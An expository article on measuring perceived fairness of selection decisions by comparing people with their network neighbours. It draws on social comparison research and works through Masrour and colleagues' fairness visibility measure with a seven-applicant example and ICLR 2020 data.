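# Judging a Decision's Fairness by Comparing People with Their Neighbours in a Network

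## Background: decisions, networks and comparisons between people

Many decisions select some people from a larger group who know one another or have much in common. A university admits some applicants, a bank grants credit to some customers, a conference accepts some papers, and a city allots a few hundred flats to people on a waiting list. One way to judge whether such a decision is fair is to check whether each person did as well as their neighbours in a network, meaning the people they have some tie to.

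Most definitions of fairness in computer science and economics consider the whole population, but hardly anyone affected by a decision can see how everyone else was treated. A rejected borrower has no access to the lender's files, but she may know that her brother and two colleagues got their loans, and psychologists who study social comparison would expect her to judge her own result against theirs. Several papers model this kind of comparison mathematically. *Fair Division via Social Comparison* (Abebe, Kleinberg and Parkes, 2016) does so for divisible goods, such as land or computing time. *Fairness Perception from a Network-Centric Perspective* (Masrour, Tan and Esfahanian, 2020) covers yes-or-no decisions, and *Perceived Fairness in Networks* (Charpentier, 2025) builds on that paper to study how the shape of the network affects who feels discriminated against.

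### Decisions about connected people

In an example from peer review, the machine-learning conference ICLR reviewed 2,212 papers for its 2020 meeting and accepted 687 of them, about 31%. Masrour and colleagues built a network in which each paper is a node, and a link joins two papers if they share an author or if their authors had worked together before. The network has 36,097 links. Because its nodes are papers rather than people, one has to imagine the authors comparing results.

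Charpentier considers peer-to-peer lending, where private individuals lend to each other through a platform, and collaborative insurance, where members cover one another's losses. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Graph Mining*, give the example of job recommendations that a program derives from a social network. Most earlier work on fair algorithms fits such cases badly because it assumes that the people in the data are independent draws from a single distribution. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* that connected people don't meet this assumption, since information about one person is also information about the people around them, and some people have many ties while others have few.

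### The vocabulary of graphs

A graph, or network, consists of nodes, one for each person, and links that each join two nodes. The neighbourhood of person i, written N(i), is the set of people one link away from i. The degree of i is the number of people in N(i).

A wider circle is often of interest too, since people hear about friends of friends. The radius is the largest number of links away that someone can be and still count as a neighbour. At radius 2, the neighbourhood of i includes everyone connected to i by a path of one or two links. Masrour and colleagues and Charpentier both collect every node that can be reached by a walk no longer than the radius. A walk can go out along a link and come straight back, so their formula, read literally, includes anyone who has a neighbour in her own neighbourhood from radius 2 onwards. This hardly matters in a network of two thousand papers, but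 it can change the result of a comparison in a network of seven people, so anyone using a radius of 2 or more has to decide whether to count the person herself.

A connected component is a set of people who can all reach one another along links and who have no links to anyone outside the set. A connected graph has only one component. Real networks often have several, as the ICLR network does, and a person's comparisons never extend beyond her own component, however large the radius. The two extremes are the complete graph, where everyone is linked to everyone else and so compares herself with the whole population, and the empty graph, where there are no links and so nobody to compare oneself with.

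Links can also run in only one direction. Abebe and colleagues use these directed links, which suit a workplace where the staff know the director's salary but the director doesn't know theirs.

The decision is a function h. In the simplest case, h(i) = 1 if the decision-maker accepts person i and h(i) = 0 otherwise. Charpentier also lets h(i) take values between 0 and 1, as the probability that i is accepted, and writes H(i) for the result that i actually gets. People with the same probability of acceptance may get different results, and their friends usually hear about the results rather than the probabilities.

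### Individual fairness and demographic parity

Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it the form that most later work uses. They start from a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, which is small when the two are alike in the respects that matter to the task at hand. A decision rule M assigns each person a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, and the rule is individually fair if

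D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y,

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. For yes-or-no decisions, and with the most common choice of D, the condition shrinks to |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ d(x, y), with h as the probability of acceptance. If two applicants are at a distance of 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of admission, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%.

The rule uses probabilities so that people's chances can change gradually as they become less alike. If it had to give everyone a definite yes or no, the gap between two people would be either 0 or 1, and any two applicants at a distance below 1 would have to get the same answer, even if they were barely alike. The drawback of using probabilities is that the condition limits differences in people's chances but not in their results. If a college draws three names by lot from seven applicants at distance 0 from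 one another, each has a 3/7 chance and the condition holds exactly, but four of them are still not chosen.

The fairness judgement depends heavily on where the distance between people comes from. Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator would typically impose the distance or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available is among the hardest parts of their approach.

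Demographic parity concerns groups. It holds when the rate of favourable decisions is the same in each of them:

P(h(i) = 1 | i belongs to group A) = P(h(i) = 1 | i belongs to group B).

According to Dong and colleagues, the usual measure of a parity violation is the absolute difference between the two rates. At ICLR 2020, the acceptance rate was 39.3% for papers with a famous author and 29.9% for other papers, a violation of 9.4 percentage points.

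Neither definition implies the other. Dwork and colleagues describe firms that, under audit, interview the required number of minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones, so the interview rates match even though the best candidates have been passed over. Conversely, suppose that the distance between people is based on credit scores, and that nine in ten members of a minority fall into the low-scoring cluster, compared with one in ten of the majority. A lender that offers everyone in that cluster the same, worse terms can satisfy individual fairness while the minority as a group does much worse.

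Neither of the two conditions uses the links in the network. If every friendship changed but the decisions, groups and distances stayed the same, a rule that met either condition would still meet it, even though the people concerned might feel very differently about their outcomes.

### "Can see" and "is similar to"

A link between two people can mean at least two things, and many disputes about fairness in networks come from confusing them.

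In an acquaintance graph, a link means that one person can see another's outcome. Abebe and colleagues, for example, draw an arrow from i to j when i can view what j received. In a similarity graph, a link means that two people are alike in the respects that matter to the decision, and it often carries a weight for how alike they are. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021) uses a similarity graph in a typical way. It adjusts a model's finished outputs, with a penalty that grows when two people joined by a heavy link get different outputs, whether or not they have ever met.

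Suppose a rejected applicant complains that her friend got in, and the admissions office replies that the friend had better marks. She is relying on an acquaintance link between them, and the office is relying on the absence of a similarity link. They may both be right about the facts. If a stranger in another city with a file identical to hers was also admitted, individual fairness may well have been violated, depending on the chance each had of admission. But she won't complain about the stranger's admission, because she will never hear of it.

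Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, keep the two graphs strictly apart. They use one matrix for the network's links and another for similarity, and make no assumption about how the similarity matrix arises. They explain that this matrix is often missing because comparing every pair in a large network takes a great deal of computation, and asking experts to judge the pairs is expensive. Their method therefore starts from a small number of known pairs and infers others.

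The acquaintance graph, by contrast, often already exists, as a friend list or a record of co-authorship. That is probably much of the reason it is tempting to use it in place of a similarity graph. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (2023) does this explicitly. The method places people at points in space so that linked people lie close together, and treats closeness as similarity. It relies on homophily, the tendency of links to join people of the same group, though according to the paper no single way of inferring similarity suits every network. Even where the inference works, it identifies people with similar social backgrounds, and two people from the same neighbourhood and school may be very different as borrowers.

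This problem has no agreed solution. Zhang and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether a fair match should be based on people's own attributes, their position in the graph, or both. How to choose the links is a separate question. For now, it is enough to ask which kind of link a network contains.

### Three roles of a neighbour

A neighbour can matter to a decision in different ways, even when everyone agrees on who is linked to whom. For example, a woman might apply for a loan on a peer-to-peer platform that her friend also uses.

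The platform may use the friend's record, age or ethnicity as an input when it decides about her. Lenders do score people this way, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that using social network data in credit scoring has led to decisions that discriminate against particular groups.

In *Your Neighbor Matters*, Yang and colleagues (2024) define interference-aware fairness, which requires a decision model to pass two tests. Self-fairness holds if the decision about a person would stay the same if her own sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, were different and her neighbours' were unchanged. Peer-fairness holds if the decision would stay the same if her neighbours' attributes were different and her own were unchanged. A lender that ignores an applicant's ethnicity but marks her down for her friends' ethnicity passes the first test and fails the second. Yang and colleagues argue that older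 measures such as demographic parity cannot capture this kind of unfairness. The applicant's complaint does not depend on whether her friends were given loans.

The friend may also affect how well she fares. If the friend gets a loan, opens a shop and hires her, she gains from a decision about somebody else. Statisticians call this interference. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018), the outcome of person i depends on which people received an intervention, and a set N(i) contains the neighbours through whom this influence runs. The notation is the same as for the people with whom i compares herself, which makes the two literatures look more alike than they are. Unlike comparison, interference does not depend on what people know about their neighbours. For example, someone who is vaccinated protects the people around them whether or not those people know about it.

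Finally, the friend may serve as a standard of comparison. The friend's loan doesn't change the woman's application, money or prospects. It changes only how she judges her own refusal, by showing her that people like her, or near her, do get loans here. The notions in the following sections formalise this role. One friend can play all three roles at once, and a real grievance often mixes them, so it helps to ask what would remain of the complaint if the friend's outcome mattered to the woman only as a comparison.

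### Seven applicants

Masrour and colleagues introduce their idea with a small picture of seven similarly qualified students applying to a prestigious university, three of whom get in. The example here uses the same students but changes who is friends with whom.

Seven people, A to G, apply to a college and are equally qualified for admission. Their network has seven links between friends: A–B, A–C, B–C, A–D, D–E, E–F and E–G. The college accepts B, C and F, and friends tell each other their results.

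| Applicant | Neighbours | Degree | Decision h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 0 (rejected) |
| B | A, C | 2 | 1 (accepted) |
| C | A, B | 2 | 1 (accepted) |
| D | A, E | 2 | 0 (rejected) |
| E | D, F, G | 3 | 0 (rejected) |
| F | E | 1 | 1 (accepted) |
| G | E | 1 | 0 (rejected) |

The links form an acquaintance graph. A similarity graph of the same people would join all 21 possible pairs, because no two of them differ in any relevant way. The acquaintance graph is connected. A, B and C all know one another, F and G know only E, and only D connects A, B and C to E, F and G. B and F, both accepted, are four links apart and have probably never heard of each other. D has no accepted friend, but D's neighbourhood at radius 2 includes all the other applicants.

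Four applicants with the same qualifications as the successful three have been turned down. Which of them has reason to feel wronged?

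## Whom people compare themselves with

That depends on whom each of the four compares herself with. A has two friends who got in and E has one, while D and G have none. If they compare themselves only with their friends, A and E have reason to feel resentful, and D and G don't. But D might be thinking of a cousin who got in last year, and A might care only about how D did. Psychologists and sociologists use the term "reference group" for the people with whom someone compares their own outcome, and several have proposed theories of who belongs in it.

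### Theories of the reference group

Leon Festinger's 1954 theory of social comparison describes how people judge their abilities and opinions. According to *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat* (1989), Festinger thought that people prefer objective tests and compare themselves with others only when they have none. In that case, he thought, they prefer someone similar to themselves, because they learn the most from that comparison. Noba's textbook chapter *Social Comparison* gives the example of a casual tennis player who compares herself with other casual players rather than professionals. Festinger also held that people feel pressure to keep improving their abilities, which would make them want to compare themselves with someone slightly better.

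*Social Comparison Processes*, an encyclopedia article, distinguishes similarity in the ability itself from similarity in attributes related to it. A borrower who was refused a loan could learn a good deal about whether the refusal was fair from the results of people with similar incomes and debts, but not much from people who were similar only in having been refused. In comparing herself with people who have similar incomes and debts, she would in effect be drawing her own similarity graph, though only among people whose results she can find out.

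The idea of relative deprivation came from a puzzling finding about American soldiers in the Second World War. Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues reported in *The American Soldier* (1949) that men in the Air Corps were less satisfied with their chances of promotion than men in the Military Police, although the Air Corps promoted far more of its men. Their explanation, as the psychologist J. Stacy Adams retells it in *Inequity in Social Exchange* (1965), was that so many airmen were promoted that those who weren't felt left behind, whereas most military policemen stayed at a low rank together. Adams points out that nobody had asked the soldiers whether they felt deprived, so Stouffer's team was explaining an odd result after the fact. He finds better support in a 1956 experiment by Spector. Among people who failed to get a promotion, those led to expect one had lower morale than those led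 to think it unlikely.

The British sociologist W. G. Runciman defined the idea more strictly in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966). He considered a person relatively deprived of something if she lacks it, wants it, believes someone else has it, and thinks it feasible that she should have it too. That other person may be herself at an earlier time or in a future she had expected. Runciman also distinguished people who feel behind others in their own group from people who feel that their whole group is behind. He thought that most people choose reference groups close to their own situation, which would explain why large inequalities often cause little resentment.

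Adams's own contribution, equity theory, concerns what people compare. They look at what someone gets in relation to what that person puts in. He builds on the sociologist George Homans, for whom an exchange is just between A and B when

(A's rewards − A's costs) / A's investments = (B's rewards − B's costs) / B's investments.

Investments are whatever people bring to the exchange and expect a return on, such as skill, effort and seniority, but also age, sex or ethnic background. People can therefore feel wronged even when outcomes are equal. *Toward an Understanding of Inequity* (Adams, 1963) repeats a story about bank clerks in Paris who did the same work for the same pay. The clerks born in Paris were dissatisfied, because they thought their Parisian upbringing entitled them to something extra. People can also accept unequal outcomes. In another of Adams's examples, a woman who earns less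 than a man for the same work doesn't feel wronged, because she too counts being male as an investment. Whether someone feels wronged is clearly a poor guide to whether they have been.

Adams leaves largely open whom people compare themselves with. It may be a colleague, a relative, a neighbour, a whole trade, or themselves in a job they used to have or hope to get. He assumes for his purposes that it will be someone comparable in at least one respect, "usually a co-worker", and leaves the rest to other researchers.

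### Whom people name, and whose pay they look up

Clark and Senik (2009), in *Who Compares to Whom?*, analysed the answers of about 19,000 people in paid work in 18 European countries. Interviewers for the European Social Survey had asked them in 2006 and 2007 whose income they would be most likely to compare with their own. Work colleagues came first with 36.3%, followed by friends with 14.9%, others with 7.1% and family members with 5.8%, while 35.9% said that they didn't compare. Of those who named anyone, 57% chose colleagues.

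The answers varied with people's work and social lives. The self-employed were less likely than employees to name colleagues. People in firms with fewer than 100 employees were more likely to name friends and family, and people who often met others socially named friends more and colleagues less. Clark and Senik also mention a survey of Chinese households by Knight and Song, in which two-thirds of respondents said that they mainly compared themselves with people in their own village. These findings give some support to using an acquaintance graph as a model of comparison, but a graph built from friendships alone would leave out colleagues, whom Europeans name most often.

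Some people may not like to admit in surveys like this that they compare themselves with others. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, asked the more concrete question of whose salaries people had looked up. In March 2008 a newspaper, the *Sacramento Bee*, had put online a searchable database of the pay of California's public employees, including those of the University of California. Card and colleagues e-mailed a random selection of employees at three of the university's campuses about the site and surveyed everyone a few days later. Almost half of those who received the e-mail had used the site, compared with about 19% of those who didn't receive it.

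At the Los Angeles campus, the survey also covered what people had searched for. Of those who visited the site because of the e-mail, 87% had looked up colleagues in their own department and 54% had looked up people in other departments on the campus. Only about a quarter had looked at other campuses or at the university's high-profile employees. They could have looked up any salary in the university, so a lack of information doesn't explain their focus on their own department. Educational psychologists have found a similar tendency for people to compare themselves with those around them. Pupils of equal ability tend to rate themselves higher at a weak school, where they are near the top, than at a strong one.

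### What happens when people find out

The California e-mail also gave Card and colleagues a way to measure how such knowledge affects people. Nobody's pay changed, and the recipients were chosen at random, so any difference between people who received the e-mail and people who didn't should come from the e-mail and what people learned through it. The researchers treated people as peers if they worked in the same department and were both faculty or both staff. They matched 6,411 survey answers to salary records and built an index of satisfaction from three questions, which asked how content people were with their pay, how content they were with their job, and whether they thought their wage was fair compared with others in their department.

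Among people earning less than the median of their peers, the e-mail lowered this index by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, about a fifth more than in the comparison group. People above the median showed no significant change on either measure. Nearly all the effect was in the lowest-paid quarter of each peer group. These figures cover everyone who got the e-mail, but about half of them never used the site, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

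Several things could have produced this result without any comparison between colleagues. The words "pay inequality" in the e-mail might alone have put low earners in a bad mood. Card and colleagues therefore sent some of the Los Angeles employees a message with the same words but a link only to the salaries of top administrators, and it had no measurable effect on low earners. A low earner might also take her colleagues' higher pay as good news, because it shows what she could earn one day. That should have raised her satisfaction, but her satisfaction fell. Card and colleagues don't think this completely settles the matter, since a person can expect a better future and still be less satisfied today. Also, only about one employee in five answered the survey.

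Some studies don't find this effect. Card and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Charness and Kuhn in which workers' effort responded strongly to their own wage and not at all to their co-workers' wages. They also cite a Dutch study by Kuhn and colleagues, which found that people were no less happy after their neighbours won the lottery. This may be because nobody decided who should win. If so, people may care less about their neighbours' luck than about how their neighbours are treated, but the Dutch result alone can't show that.

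It is also hard to tell from the California experiment whether low earners resented their colleagues' pay or the university that set it. Ho and Su (2009), in *Peer-Induced Fairness in Games*, separated the two with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, both get nothing. According to an earlier version, *A Theory of Peer-induced Fairness in Games* (2008), 57 students played 24 rounds each. In every round, a proposer divided 100 points, worth a dollar, with one responder and then another 100 points with a second responder. Before the second game, the second responder saw her peer's offer with a random −20, −10, 0, 10 or 20 points added. She had to guess the true offer and earned a few points if she was right. The peer's offer had no effect on her own money, so it could matter to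 her only as a standard of comparison.

Ho and Su describe the second responder's satisfaction with a formula. If she accepts s points and believes that her peer's offer was p points, it is

U = s − δ · max(0, (100 − s) − s) − ρ · max(0, p − s),

and if she rejects, it is 0. The number δ measures how much she minds getting less than the proposer, and ρ how much she minds getting less than her peer. The 2008 estimates were δ = 0.492 and ρ = 1.327. Take an offer of 30 points. The proposer would keep 70, which costs the responder 0.492 × 40, or about 20 points of satisfaction. This leaves her with about 10, so she accepts. If she believes that her peer's offer was 40, she loses another 13 points, ends up at about −3, and rejects. In the published version, Ho and Su put the concern about the peer at twice the concern about the proposer. These are averages over very different people, though, as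 the model classes about half of the students as caring only about their own money.

The effect looks even larger in the raw figures, where responders rejected 23.3% of offers when they thought their peer's had been higher and about 4% otherwise. Part of this gap arises because an offer below the peer's is usually also low, but the peer's offer still had an effect when Ho and Su accounted for the size of the responder's own. The proposers seem to have understood this, since they offered the second responder more when the hint was high and less when it was low, even if they had been generous to the first.

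The hint contained random noise, so chance partly determined what each responder believed about her peer. The result is therefore strong evidence that the belief itself mattered. It doesn't show whom people would choose to compare themselves with, because Ho and Su supplied the peer. Asking for a guess also made the comparison hard to avoid.

In ordinary life people have several neighbours and can drop the ones they dislike. Nishi, Shirado and colleagues, in *Inequality and visibility of wealth in experimental social networks* (2015), recreated this in a game with 1,462 participants in 80 sessions. Each session placed about 17 people in a random network, where they started with about five neighbours each. In each of ten rounds, participants chose whether to cooperate by giving up 50 units of wealth per neighbour so that every neighbour gained 100. Some of them could then make or break links.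 Participants always knew which neighbours had cooperated, but they could see their neighbours' wealth only in some sessions.

When people could see their neighbours' wealth, cooperation was about 21 percentage points lower, people had about one fewer neighbour, and average wealth was about 490 units lower, in a game where the average starting sum was 500. Nishi and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In the networks with the most unequal start, the final coefficient was about 0.10 higher when wealth was visible, but visibility made no significant difference to it in networks where everyone started with the same amount.

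Nishi and colleagues randomly assigned who could see what, so these differences can be attributed to the visibility of wealth. The reason for the effect is less certain, because they recorded what participants did but not what they felt. They suggest social comparison, a sense of being in a competition and a fear of coming last as possible explanations.

### Do people mainly look upward?

People may prefer to compare themselves with those who are doing better, or they may compare themselves with people doing better and people doing worse, and mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead. The evidence for these two claims differs.

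In *A Social Comparison Theory Meta-Analysis 60+ Years On*, Gerber, Wheeler and Suls (2018) pooled more than six decades of research on whom people choose to compare themselves with. When participants could choose between someone better and someone worse than themselves, they strongly preferred the better one. They didn't mostly choose the worse one even when their self-esteem was under threat, although many psychologists had expected them to. The preference for someone better was less clear when participants could also choose someone at their own level. Most people have that option outside a laboratory, so the strong result probably overstates how much they compare themselves with people who are better.

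Clark and Senik reach the same conclusion less directly. Their respondents also rated how important it was to them to compare incomes, on a scale from 0 to 6. Each additional point was associated with happiness about 0.09 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. If people mostly compared themselves with those who earn less, those who cared most about comparing should have been happier, so Clark and Senik infer that most comparisons are with people who earn more. The inference is fragile because the survey did not record what the respondents' colleagues or friends earned. Clark and Senik also concede that the causation may run the other way, with unhappy people comparing more to explain their unhappiness.

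There is better evidence that being behind matters more than being ahead. In California, learning about colleagues' pay hurt the low earners and had no measurable effect on the high earners. Ho and Su's responders rejected 3.6% of offers when they thought they were ahead of their peer and 4.5% when they thought they were level, which is hardly a difference. But the game is a poor test of whether people enjoy being ahead, because a responder can show displeasure by rejecting an offer but can show delight only by accepting it, which she would have done anyway.

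Adams expected people to be uneasy about being ahead. In his theory overpayment is also an inequity, although people tolerate more of it because they can attribute it to good luck. He relies on Elliott Jaques, who reported that British workers earning 10% less than the fair level felt actively aggrieved, while those earning 10 to 15% above it felt favoured and somewhat uneasy. The California results don't show whether Adams was right, because a group in which some people are pleased and others embarrassed could easily show no change on average. When Card and colleagues compared people with the whole campus instead of their department, they did find that faculty members above the median became more satisfied. Professors may compare themselves with a wider circle than other staff do, although the sample included fairly few professors.

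The experiment by Nishi and colleagues fits least well with the idea that only people who are behind react. When wealth was visible in the most unequal networks, participants who were richer than their average neighbour were less likely to cooperate than poorer ones. In networks where everyone started with equal wealth, the richer participants were more likely to cooperate. Neither pattern appeared when wealth was hidden. So people do pay attention to those below them, and being ahead changes how they treat others, even if it does little for their satisfaction. Falling behind still seems to hurt more than getting ahead pleases.

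### An average or particular people?

Most of these studies can't show whether people compare themselves with an average or with particular individuals, because their designs don't distinguish the two. Ho and Su's responder has only one peer, so that peer is also the average of her peers. Nishi and colleagues chose to compare each participant's wealth with her neighbours' average, which doesn't show that she made the same comparison. Clark and Senik's respondents had to pick a group from a card, so someone who compared himself only with one brother-in-law would have had to answer "family members".

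The California experiment comes closest to a test. Card and colleagues checked whether people responded to the distance between their pay and the median or to their rank among their peers. Suppose a woman earns $60,000. In one department, her four colleagues earn $61,000, $62,000, $63,000 and $64,000, so she ranks last but is only $2,000 below the median. In another, they earn $50,000, $70,000, $80,000 and $90,000, so she is $10,000 below the median but earns more than one colleague. The second department should upset her more if people mind the distance, and the first should if they mind their rank. When Card and colleagues put both measures into the same model, rank predicted the reactions of low earners and distance no longer had a significant effect.

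A person's rank depends on how many colleagues earn more than she does, so this result is some evidence that people compare themselves with others one at a time rather than with a typical salary. It doesn't prove that anyone has particular colleagues in mind, since a person may just know that she is near the bottom of the list.

All of this evidence concerns amounts of money. For a yes-or-no decision, it matters less which comparison people make. A rejected applicant with at least one admitted friend has done worse than that friend and worse than her friends' average, which is above zero. A and E are therefore behind by either comparison, although A, who saw two of her three friends admitted, may well take it harder than E, who saw one.

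## Doing at least as well as the average neighbour

Masrour and colleagues turn the comparison with friends into a score. The fairness perception of person i, written f(i), is 1 if her result is at least as good as her neighbours' results led her to expect, and 0 if it is worse:

f(i) = 1 if h(i) ≥ E(i), and f(i) = 0 otherwise.

Here h(i) is again the decision about i, and E(i) is the result she expects, a number between 0 and 1. The score is calculated from the network and the decisions, without asking i how she feels. It relies on the assumption, which Masrour and colleagues take from Adams's equity theory, that people judge what they get against what they think they should get. Below, "feels wronged" means only that a person's score is 0.

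### What a person expects

The simplest expectation is the average of the neighbours' decisions, and Charpentier uses exactly that. But an applicant with poor marks has little reason to expect a place just because her brilliant friends got one. Masrour and colleagues therefore give each person a second number, y(i), which is 1 if she merits acceptance and 0 if she doesn't. They then average only over neighbours with the same y:

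E(i) = (accepted neighbours of equal merit) / (all neighbours of equal merit).

Suppose a well-qualified applicant has five friends. Two are well qualified, and one of them got in. The other three are poorly qualified, and none of them got in. The plain average is 1/5, but her expectation is 1/2.

A link now counts only if it joins two people who know each other and are alike in merit, which makes the acquaintance graph a little more like the similarity graph. This answers the admissions office's reply that the friend had better marks, but only if the marks put the two applicants on different sides of the line. Since y has only two values, an outstanding applicant and one who barely qualifies count as equals.

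The restriction also means that a well-qualified applicant can count as fairly treated when most people would think she had an excellent complaint. If a college turns down her and her one well-qualified friend but admits her three poorly qualified friends, her expectation is 0, because no friend of equal merit got in. The formula is undefined for someone with no neighbour of equal merit, because it divides 0 by 0. Charpentier sets the average to 0 for a person without neighbours. Under the same convention here, someone with no neighbour of equal merit would always count as fairly treated.

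### Four axioms

Masrour and colleagues list four axioms that a measure of fairness perception should satisfy, and prove that the threshold rule satisfies them for a family of expectations. They don't claim that their own expectation is the only reasonable one.

The locality axiom requires i's score to depend only on her own result and her neighbours' results. If the college gave F's place to G, A's score would stay the same, since A knows neither of them. By the monotonicity axiom, i's score can't fall when her own result improves and her neighbours' results stay the same. By the neighbourhood expectation axiom, her score can't rise when her neighbours' results improve and her own stays the same, because she then has more reason to expect a good result herself.

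The homogeneity axiom requires two people in identical positions to have the same score. Their positions are identical if the first person and her neighbours can be matched one to one with the second person and hers, so that links, decisions, merits and personal attributes all agree. The matching must also pair the two people with each other, a condition that Masrour and colleagues leave out. Without it the axiom would be too strong. For example, if three equally qualified people are all friends with one another and two are accepted, each person and her neighbours form the same group of three, so the rejected one would need the same score as the other two.

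An expectation that depends only on the neighbours' results does not change when i's own result does, so a better result can only help her reach it. If the neighbours do better, the expectation rises or stays the same, and i may fall short of it with the same result as before. Locality and homogeneity follow because the rule uses only i's result and those of her neighbours.

The four axioms are weak requirements. A measure that gave everyone a score of 1 whatever happened would also satisfy them. So would a rule under which people expect acceptance only if more than half of their comparable neighbours got in. Under that rule, A would still feel wronged, since two of her three friends got in, but E, with one in three, would not. The axioms exclude some bad measures, but using the average is a separate assumption.

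### The seven applicants, one and two links away

The seven applicants are equally qualified, so everyone's expectation is the plain average of her neighbours' decisions.

| Applicant | Decision h | Average at radius 1 | Score at radius 1 | Average at radius 2 | Score at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
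| E | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

At radius 1, only A and E feel wronged, so five of the seven applicants have a score of 1. At radius 2, with the college's decisions unchanged, D hears about B, C and F, and G hears about F, so all four rejected applicants feel wronged and only three of the seven have a score of 1.

The averages in the table exclude the person herself. Including her at radius 2 would change some averages but no scores, because her result is at least as good as the average with her included exactly when it is at least as good as the average of the others.

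With yes-or-no decisions, the comparison with an average is stricter than it sounds, because one accepted friend among a hundred is enough to make a rejected person feel wronged. An accepted person always has a score of 1, even if all her friends were rejected. The rule therefore leaves out the unease that Adams expected people to feel when they are ahead.

### From individual scores to groups

Fairness visibility is the share of a group's members whose score is 1. For all seven applicants together it is 5/7 at radius 1 and 3/7 at radius 2. Masrour and colleagues say two groups have fairness visibility parity when their visibility is the same, and they propose comparing groups this way to see whether a decision favours one of them.

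Since every accepted person has a score of 1, and a rejected person has one only if no comparable neighbour got in, one can split visibility into two parts:

fairness visibility = acceptance rate + share of the group who are rejected and have no accepted neighbour of equal merit.

The second part measures how many rejected people don't know of a comparable success. It is never negative, so visibility is never below the acceptance rate. As the radius grows, people see more results and lose none, so the second part never increases.

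At a small radius, the second part can be large enough to mislead. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E, F and G to another, and the college accepted two-thirds of the first group and a quarter of the second. At radius 1, visibility is 2/3 in the first group and 3/4 in the second, because D and G have no accepted friends, so the group with the much lower acceptance rate appears slightly more content. At radius 2, the figures are 2/3 and 1/4, the same as the acceptance rates.

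### Why visibility approaches the acceptance rate

Masrour and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the graph is connected and the decision-maker accepts at least one person at each level of merit that occurs in the population.

The diameter of a connected graph is the number of links between the two people furthest apart. Once the radius reaches the diameter, everyone's neighbourhood contains everyone else. Each rejected person then has an accepted neighbour of equal merit, so her expectation is above 0 and her score is 0. Each accepted person has a result of 1, which no average can exceed, so her score is 1. Since exactly the accepted people have a score of 1, each group's visibility equals its acceptance rate.

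Visibility reaches the acceptance rate at a finite radius, often one much smaller than the diameter. A radius is large enough if every rejected person has an accepted person of equal merit within it. In the network of seven, a radius of 2 was enough, although the diameter, the distance from B to F, is 4.

As a corollary, two groups have equal visibility at every sufficiently large radius if and only if they have equal acceptance rates (demographic parity). Masrour and colleagues state this for any connected network, but it also needs the condition on merit. If a college admits exactly the applicants who merit a place, no rejected person has an accepted neighbour of equal merit at any radius, so everyone's score is 1. Visibility is then equal across groups even if the college admits 60% of one group and 20% of the other.

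If that college admits one undeserving applicant by mistake, every rejected applicant feels wronged at full view. Further mistakes of the same kind make no difference to those still rejected, so visibility at a large radius does not show how often the decision-maker makes mistakes.

Charpentier summarises the theorem as "perceived fairness converges to objective fairness", which is true in the sense that differences between groups approach the differences in their acceptance rates. But the level of visibility also depends on the number of places, so a low figure may mean only that there were few. If the college had allocated the three places by lot among its seven equally good applicants, nobody could accuse it of favouritism, yet visibility at full view would still be 3/7. If it had rejected all seven, every expectation would be 0 and visibility would be 1, as Masrour and colleagues note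 for any decision-maker who accepts no one.

### Chances and results

Charpentier allows a decision to give people chances of acceptance. People can then compare either those chances or their actual results, and the two comparisons have different limits.

If people compare chances, i's score is 1 when h(i) is at least the average chance in her neighbourhood. At full view everyone's neighbourhood average is the population average, so a group's visibility is the share of its members whose chance is at least that average. Suppose that two groups are of equal size, and that everyone in the first has a chance of 0.51 and everyone in the second a chance of 0.49. The population average is 0.50, so visibility is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. This is the largest possible gap in visibility, although the chances differ by only two percentage points, and a difference of a thousandth of a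 point would produce the same gap. If everyone in both groups had a chance of exactly 0.50, visibility would be 1 in both.

The measure can also differ between groups whose average chances are equal. Suppose everyone in the first group has a chance of 0.5, while half the second group have 0.9 and half have 0.1. Each group's average is 0.5, so demographic parity holds, but visibility at full view is 1 in the first group and 1/2 in the second. The 2025 preprint gave the acceptance rate as the limit for chances too, which Charpentier corrected in the 2026 version in *Network Science*.

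If people compare results instead, they are back to a yes or a no, and each rejected person feels wronged as soon as she sees one acceptance. With independent draws for each person, and averages over all neighbours regardless of merit, the expected visibility of a group at full view is

(average chance of acceptance in the group) + p₀,

where p₀ is the probability that nobody in the whole population gets in. The extra term is there because people who see only rejections don't feel wronged. To find p₀, one multiplies together everyone's chance of rejection. For seven applicants who each have an independent chance of 3/7, it is (4/7)⁷, or about 2%, so expected visibility is about 45% instead of 43%. For two groups of a hundred people with chances of 0.51 and 0.49, p₀ is negligible, and visibility goes to about 51% and 49%.

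A college that always fills three places doesn't draw independently, and its p₀ is 0. Friends usually know only each other's results, but if a lending platform displayed its members' scores, members could compare their chances. Small differences would then matter a great deal to this measure.

### Papers at ICLR 2020

Masrour and colleagues applied their measure to the 2,212 papers in the ICLR network. They counted an author as famous if he or she had one of the 500 highest h-indexes on a Google Scholar list. The h-index measures how often others cite a researcher's work. Of the papers, 272 had at least one famous author. They measured merit by the reviewers' average rating and set y to 1 if it was above 5. They chose this threshold because it made the number of acceptable papers, 706, as close as possible to the 687 that the conference accepted.

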